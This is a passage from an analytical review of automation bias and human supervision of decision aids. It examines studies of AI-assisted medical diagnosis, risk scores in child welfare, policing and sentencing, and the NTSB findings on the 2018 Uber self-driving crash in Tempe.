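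Experience helped in other imaging studies too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Zerilli and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that experts succumb to automation bias as readily as novices, at least when reading images.

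Radiologists can still do better with AI than without it. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, but any such loss was smaller than the gain. The aid in Skitka's experiment brought a similar mix of gain and loss.

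### Wrong advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it again, but checking a language model's written diagnosis may take as much thought as working out the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez hypothesizes that this makes such advice harder to use well.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians perform when an AI's advice is wrong, in a randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* that began in June 2025. The registration lists 50 participants, and the results cover 44 physicians from a single country, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. One group received unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases. Assessors graded the answers without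 knowing which group each physician was in. The group given the erroneous suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower.

The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to automation bias. But all of them had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25. Skitka found that a short briefing helped, which is a reason not to dismiss training because of this trial.

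Doctors can also underuse good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions and got worse answers than it could have given. Or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be the same mistake the clerk makes in reversing correct marks.

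The results of the Qazi and Goh trials are consistent. Physicians who cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones will accept some bad answers and reject some good ones. Urging them to be more sceptical would reduce the errors seen in Qazi's trial, but might well lead physicians like those in Goh's to make even less use of the model's ability. They lack an easy way to find out which answers to doubt.

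### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the usual reading of Qazi's trial. In their view, it shows how wrong information from any source affects a diagnosis, rather than a bias towards machines. A physician who read the same wrong answer in a textbook or heard it from a specialist might also have lost 14 points.

The trial cannot settle this, because both groups received their advice from a language model. It needed a third group who received the same erroneous text on the same cases but believed that a human specialist had written it. If that group lost as many points, the physicians were deferring to advice in general. If it lost fewer, the difference would measure how much more physicians defer to a machine.

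Gaube and colleagues had already made this comparison with X-rays in *Do as AI say* (2021). People had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better when the advice was accurate than when it was not, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. The stated source did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. This supports Zwaan and her co-authors, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were twice as high under one label as under the other.

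Later evidence is mixed. In a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they believed that the advice came from an AI. All the advice in that study was correct, so greater deference to the AI would have produced this result, and the study did not test how physicians would respond to wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites older work by Madhavan and Wiegmann, in which people judged a machine expert more harshly than a human one for the same rate of errors. Doctors may therefore trust a machine more than a colleague until its first visible mistake, and less afterwards.

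A group with no advice would show how many of the errors physicians would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians held 260 consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the physician could not see. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while those who could not see it arrived at the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time.

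About seven-tenths of the apparent deference was therefore coincidence, because doctors on their own also got wrong the cases that the assistant got wrong. The remaining gap of 17 points was not statistically significant, but a study of 13 physicians was unlikely to detect any but a very large gap. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the physician listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided physicians were not allowed to look anything up, as they could in practice.

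The objection is a stronger argument against the name "automation bias" than against the control problem. A doctor who accepts a machine's wrong diagnosis has failed to catch its error, even if they would have accepted the same diagnosis from a colleague. The objection matters more when a hospital chooses a remedy. If doctors defer to machines in particular, teaching them how the machines fail should help. If they defer to any plausible answer they see before reaching their own, the hospital should consider when the advice appears on the screen, and asking a second doctor who has also seen it may achieve little. A mistaken colleague misleads the few people who ask, while a mistaken model can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it. Experiments with labels don't capture this difference in scale.

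### Reversed judgements and anchoring in pathology

Researchers can distinguish errors the machine caused from those the doctor would have made anyway by recording the doctor's own judgement beforehand. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then estimated it again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

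The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Researchers call this a negative consultation, and its rate was 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other branches of medicine. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but when they happened under time pressure, the final estimates were further from the truth.

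The 7% rate isn't directly comparable to the sharp drop in accuracy in Dratsch's experiment, because Rosbach and colleagues counted only answers that changed from right to wrong, while Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong answer that accompanied a wrong suggestion. The 7% may also be somewhat too high as a measure of the AI's effect. People who estimate a percentage by eye will give different answers two weeks apart even without AI, and some of those changes will be from right to wrong. A control group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how many.

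The study also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI predicts 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the AI and 1 if the pathologist adopts its number. It is undefined when the AI's prediction equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. Rosbach and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. The prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own estimate, and it had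 more weight under time pressure than without it.

Giving the AI's prediction about half the weight is not obviously a mistake, although the pathology study describes it as anchoring bias. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, their average is the best guess, and if the AI is more accurate than the expert, its estimate deserves more than half the weight. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is often too little. The average weight therefore cannot show that the experts relied on the AI too much. The problem is that, on particular images, they moved towards a wrong prediction as they would have towards a right one.

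Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. So if a hospital asks its pathologists how sure they are of an AI-assisted result, their answers may partly reflect how closely they followed the AI.

### Sixty patients with the wrong labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that most physicians did not discover that the AI was wrong, even though they received feedback after every decision. Such feedback should help if people stay careless because they never learn of a machine's failures.

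In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with a drug of unproven value. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not indicate how well the drug would work, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it.

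The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

The feedback was hard to use because the physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look true. At the rates they gave the drug, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the others, because fewer of the others received it. To discover the error, physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

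This explanation does not cover the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. The rating for the "highly sensitive" group is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients in both experiments, even though the drug worked in only one of them. Perhaps many physicians reported how often treated patients got better without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway, a mistake that has little to do with AI. The effect of the labels is the gap between the ratings for the two groups, about 19 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second.

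It is also unclear whether the physicians trusted the labels because a machine had produced them. In an earlier study by the same team, anonymous internet users showed the same pattern even though the researchers had not stressed that the classification came from an AI. The participants were different, so this is an imperfect control, but the result fits the objection by Zwaan and her co-authors. The objection also fits the finding that neither the physicians' attitudes towards AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how they gave the drug.

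People's reported trust in AI recommendations may generally be a poor guide to whether they accept them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported lower trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their task was artificial. The physicians had no patient histories or test results, had reported their own profession on an online survey platform, and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. Doctors generally learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and sixty patients may not have seemed enough. The experiments still suggest that feedback helps only if it reveals the error. The warning light in the life-support simulation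 revealed it, but when a drug works 70% of the time, one patient's failure to recover doesn't show whether the label was wrong. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice errors that appear only in the statistics, so someone has to track results across patients.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, may lose skills they don't practise, which is the currency problem. The first direct evidence of this that Sánchez found in medicine comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

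During a colonoscopy, a computer-aided detection system marks possible growths on the video as the doctor moves the camera. Randomised trials show that it raises the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In one trial with 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with the system and 40.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who have worked with such a system perform when it is off. At four centres in Poland, they compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

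Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower following exposure to AI.

The weakness is that nobody assigned the exposure at random. The researchers compared records from before and after the centres introduced AI, so any other difference between the two periods could have contributed, including the season, the staff's workload or the mix of patients. The mix of patients is a particular worry because doctors who have the AI may prefer to use it for some kinds of patient, and those who have a colonoscopy without it may no longer resemble the patients of three months earlier. Adjustment can correct only for recorded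 differences. The study also lacked a comparison group of centres that went without AI for the whole six months, which would have revealed any general decline.

If the effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the system. Suppose that AI raises the detection rate by 14 points when it is on, and that the habit of using it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. A centre would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures. In another randomised trial, the gain was only about 9 points, which would raise the threshold to about 40%. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different countries and different doctors, and it leaves out patients whose colonoscopies take place when the system fails.

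Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark something and begun searching less actively themselves. A trial could distinguish the two by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, then having all of them work without it and tracking their detection rates each month. If those who had used AI had only become less attentive, their rates should recover quickly, perhaps within a few weeks. Recovery would take longer if they had lost skill and needed practice to rebuild it.

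## Officials who decide with a risk score

Officials who decide whether to investigate a family, protect a woman from her former husband or release a prisoner must act on a forecast. Nobody can check that forecast when the decision is made, whereas a biopsy can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Even if a family rated "high risk" later comes to no harm, the rating was not necessarily wrong.

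People given forecasts also show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. After seeing a program make mistakes, they ignore it even when it predicts better than they do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis and algorithm aversion in prediction. An official with a risk score could plausibly show either.

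### The Allegheny screening tool

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to the family. In August 2016 the county began giving call workers a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

The first version used two statistical models. One estimated the probability that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. Both used county records about everyone connected with the report, including records of past welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker saw the highest score either model gave any child in the report.

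Neither model predicted abuse itself. Removal depends partly on the agency's own decisions, and a new report depends on someone choosing to make one. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily than others, the tool could predict new reports accurately and still overstate the danger to children in poor families.

Call workers could usually override the score, and the county did not expect them to follow it every time, because it left out much of what the caller had said. But if any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

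Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who spent time with the call workers for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), thought the model was changing their judgement. Workers recorded their own estimate of the risk before they saw the score. By her account, they had asked to be able to change that estimate afterwards, which suggested that they trusted the model more than themselves.

Moving towards the model's score can be reasonable, for the same reason that the pathologists may have been reasonable to give an AI's estimate half the weight. It would be a mistake if workers moved just as far when the score was wrong. If their request had been granted, workers who revised their estimates to match the score would also have erased the county's only record of what they thought without it.

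A technical fault later let researchers see how workers responded to wrong scores. For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the calculation left out parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct score for each report up to December 2017 and compared it with the score shown to the worker. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

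The tool changed which reports the county screened in. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but among reports that met the model's standard for the mandatory flag, it rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after.

Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the score blindly. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They screened in reports that should have carried the mandatory flag about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who then visited the families largely agreed with them. In the same score range, they opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

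Workers did less well when the score was too high. They screened in 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory flag and 57% of those that showed it by mistake, a modest difference in the right direction. Below the highest band, workers showed no clear sign of telling inflated scores from correct ones. The evidence that workers avoided omission errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they avoided commission errors. Perhaps an alarming call gives a worker a much stronger reason to distrust a low score than an unalarming call gives to distrust a high one.

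A "wrong" score in this study also means one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Workers in the study could make up for missing data because they had the call and could look up the records themselves, but the study does not show that they would notice if the model misjudged a certain kind of family even with perfect data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers had learned to read the records before the tool arrived, and they ask whether later recruits would do as well. The question has become more pressing because anyone who has joined the hotline since 2016 has learned the job with a score on the screen. In late 2018 the county introduced a second version of the tool, which predicts only removal from home, and left the decision with the call workers.

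### Police who keep the program's rating

In Spain, police officers seem to change their program's output far less often. Since 2007, the interior ministry has run VioGén, a system for cases of violence by a partner or former partner. When a woman reports such violence, an officer answers a fixed list of questions about the incident, the man and her circumstances. The program converts the answers into a risk level, which guides how much protection the police give her. An officer who thinks the level is too low can raise it.

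Officials told *The New York Times* in 2024 that officers accept the program's risk level about 95% of the time. The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after the program rated her at low risk in 2022. It also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings, in which the program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

These deaths show how much can depend on the rating, but they are weaker evidence about the officers than they seem. If most women who report violence receive one of the lower ratings, many of the killings will be among them, even if each of these women is in much less danger than a woman rated "extreme". One would need the rate of killings at each level to judge the program, and to judge the officers' supervision of it, one would need to know what they would have decided without it and whether they had evidence that should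 have changed their minds.

The officer also supplies the answers that the program uses to calculate its rating. If a frightened woman plays down what has happened, the officer's judgement and the rating will both be wrong in the same way. A call worker in Allegheny was better placed to notice an error, because the score came from databases and the worker had also heard the call. An officer who already suspects great danger may answer the doubtful questions in a way that raises the rating, so that the officer's judgement has shaped it before there is anything to override.

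A revised system, VioGén 2, came into use in 2025 and removed the lowest risk level, which had meant no appreciable risk. This limits the harm from a rating that is too low, but it gives officers no new reason to doubt the rating.

### Do people defer to the machine or to the advice?

Researchers disagree about whether doctors' decisions would suffer as much from a colleague's wrong advice as from a machine's, and the same question applies to officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested it with a decision typical of public administration. They gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who believed a human expert had.

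A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. As in the first experiment, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

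Selective adherence undermines a common argument for risk scores, that a program will treat everyone alike where officials do not. Even if the program treats everyone alike, outcomes will be unequal if officials accept its harsh predictions for one group and question them for another, and an audit of the program alone would not detect this.

These two experiments studied members of the public, and the evidence about officials is mixed. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. This looks like selective adherence, though the judges may have known things about the defendants that the ratings didn't reflect. But in Allegheny, screening rates for the highest-risk reports rose for both black and white children after the county adopted the tool,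 and slightly more for white children.

A large experiment with professionals did find extra deference to a machine, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed them which of the five answers were correct. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or an AI, then asked them for their own mark.

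The "grading fairness gap" is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. It does not compare groups of pupils. When teachers were shown a harsh mark, the gap was 22% larger for those who thought an AI had given it. When the mark was lenient, this belief made no significant difference.

The 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' county, subject and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages were 1.39 points for the colleague and 1.59 for the AI, a difference of 14%. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.50 points, or 8% to 36%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

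Both groups shared a much larger failure, which was that they did not fully correct the harsh mark. It was three points too low, and even teachers who attributed it to a colleague left it almost 1.5 points too low on average, although the right and wrong answers were listed for them. Most of the under-correction therefore had nothing to do with AI. Some of it may not have been a failure, since teachers may not think that four correct answers out of five must earn exactly 8.

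The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a belief that the harsh AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human marker in both the harsh and the lenient case. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may partly have been justifying a choice they had already made.

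De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on courts in Maryland, where people made mistakes when calculating the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly severe. An agency that wants to know which errors its staff will miss therefore has to test them with scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high. Overall, the evidence that people defer more to machines than to other people is weak, but people clearly give wrong advice too much weight, whether they think it comes from a machine or a person.

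### Written warnings and the Loomis case

Courts have tried warning judges not to give risk scores too much weight. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which put him at high risk. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score when the company kept its method secret.

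In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use the program. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that:

- the company does not disclose how the program weighs the factors or calculates the score;
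- the score rests on data about groups, so it cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge who reads this warning learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the defendant in court or by how much. The warning is also the same on every report, like Skitka's ineffective "Verify" prompt. The briefing that did help her students covered their own weaknesses, whereas this warning covers only the program's. A judge could accept every point in it and still let a "high risk" label influence how they read the rest of the file.

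Newer evidence suggests that a warning can help people notice errors. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. Of those warned that the AI could err, 93% later reported noticing mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often it erred, 24.4% and 20.5%, did not differ significantly. These participants could see the samples they were classifying, whereas a judge cannot see whether a risk score is wrong, because the outcome it predicts has not happened yet.

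A more specific warning would describe the likely bias behind each recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 48 Americans who had no legal expertise. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS data. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly the AI was supposedly biased against an ethnic group. The recommendations and charts were simulated.

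The chart did not significantly reduce reliance on the AI. Participants agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without it and 56.6% with it. Their accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The claim in the title rests on a different measure. For each participant, Daish and colleagues took the difference in accuracy between judging black and white parole candidates, ignoring which group came out ahead. On average, this gap fell from 27 percentage points when people decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But the number of decisions doubled at each step, which alone would shrink the gap. With only four candidates from each group, a participant who has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time will often, by luck, judge three correctly in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The expected gap for such a participant is about 27 points for 8 decisions, 19 for 16 and 14 for 32.

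Chance alone would therefore produce nearly all of the reported decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the calculation suggests otherwise. Such charts may still reduce bias, but a fair test would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition. Researchers have far more evidence on the broader question of whether explanations help people catch a machine's errors.

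### What an agreement rate can show

Agreement rates such as 59% and 95% show how much recommendations influence people only when compared with how often those people would have agreed anyway. In the parole study, the researchers balanced the recommendations so that half were right and half were wrong for every kind of candidate. A participant who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%, so the 59% agreement rate shows that the AI did influence people, though not by much.

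The baseline for VioGén is unknown. Suppose that a person and a program each make the same kind of yes-or-no decision without seeing the other's answer. If the person is right with probability h and the program with probability m, and their errors are independent, then:

expected agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

If the officer and the program were independent and each right 95% of the time, they would agree in 90.5% of cases without any deference. If each were right only 60% of the time, as the parole participants were, they would agree in just 52%. Violence is difficult to forecast, and VioGén has several levels of risk instead of two, so 95% agreement would be surprisingly high for independent assessors. But the officer and the program are not independent, because they work from the same answers. They could agree almost always, and be wrong together, even if the officer never saw the program's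 score.

Agreement can also be sensible. An officer who knows only what is in the questionnaire, and forecasts less accurately than the program, would do well to accept its rating every time, because overriding it would add more errors than it fixed. A low agreement rate does not prove that officials are checking carefully, either. An official who rejected one rating in three at random would look independent but would mostly make the decisions worse.

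A better sign of automation bias is agreement that stays just as high when the machine is wrong and the official has the evidence to see it. The fault in Allegheny accidentally made that comparison possible. A police force could partly test for automation bias by having officers record their own rating, in a sample of cases, before the program shows its level. The agreement between these initial ratings and the program's would provide the missing baseline, and any rise in agreement after officers saw the program's level would measure its influence. To learn whether that influence was excessive, the force would still have to find out which rating was better supported in the cases where officers changed their minds.

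## The safety driver in the Tempe crash and drivers who supervise a car

The supervisor of a self-driving car has a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake while the car keeps moving, whereas an official who doubts a risk score can reread the file before deciding.

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

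### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
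| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not correctly predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore registered her as a series of new objects, each stationary or moving with the traffic. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

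With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software only then registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause for the software to recheck the hazard and the driver to take over, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Nothing alerted the driver that the pause had begun. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 0.71 g. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before the impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

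The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. When it began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 68 feet. Immediate full braking might just have saved her, though this estimate leaves out the time brakes take to reach full force. Even if the car had still hit her, it would have been going more slowly.

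The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Without the driver's help, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash with a dummy, the car either missed it or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. Emergency braking is the reversed arrangement that Wiener and Curry described, in which the person drives and the machine monitors, but Uber relied on a person to monitor the machine.

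### What the safety driver was doing

About six seconds before the impact, the safety driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test equipment, but its log showed no interaction at that time. The phone was outside the view of the camera in the car. Streaming records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account since 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached the public road.

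An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in clear view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. The driver would actually have had somewhat longer, because a car takes longer to cover the remaining distance when it is braking than when it holds its speed.

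The glance at the phone was part of a pattern. While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down at the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called this prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker's objection to the word "complacency" is weaker here than in most accident investigations, because the camera recorded how often she had been checking the road.

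It is harder to establish why she checked so little. She had put the phone in place before leaving the garage, and someone who watches television while supervising a car might do the same in a job with no automation. But she had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had little reason from experience to expect trouble. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber also caught 18 of its operators breaking the rule against phones, and it probably missed others because it seldom looked at the camera footage unless someone had reported a problem.

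Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and logged unusual events. Uber then simplified the logging, moved it to a tablet on the dashboard and had the driver do it alone, which let the company run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a safeguard.

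Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as students who worked alone, so a second person with a laptop might not have noticed Herzberg either. But a colleague's presence might have discouraged the driver from watching television for 39 minutes. The NTSB similarly described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities as well as an extra observer.

Uber had few other measures against complacency. It told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them alert, but rarely checked whether they did. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack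 of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera that alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Why watching is harder than driving

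A driver who is steering has to keep looking at the road, or the car soon leaves its lane. When the car steers itself, looking away has no immediate consequence. The psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that low workload also reduces the amount of attention a person has available. In a driving simulator, they gave people a side task to do whenever the driving allowed. The more of the driving the car did, the fewer correct answers people gave per second spent looking at the task.

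People with time to spare may have worked through the side task more slowly, which would produce the same result. In the cockpit simulations, people who only had to monitor caught nearly every failure, though a safety driver may supervise for weeks before anything serious happens. The driver in Tempe also had a competing task, which she had brought with her.

A supervisor who does notice a hazard has been doing almost nothing, and has only a second or two to understand the scene, decide whether the car will deal with it, and take hold of the wheel. Someone already driving has their hands on the wheel and a rough idea of what the nearby traffic is doing, and can slow down early.

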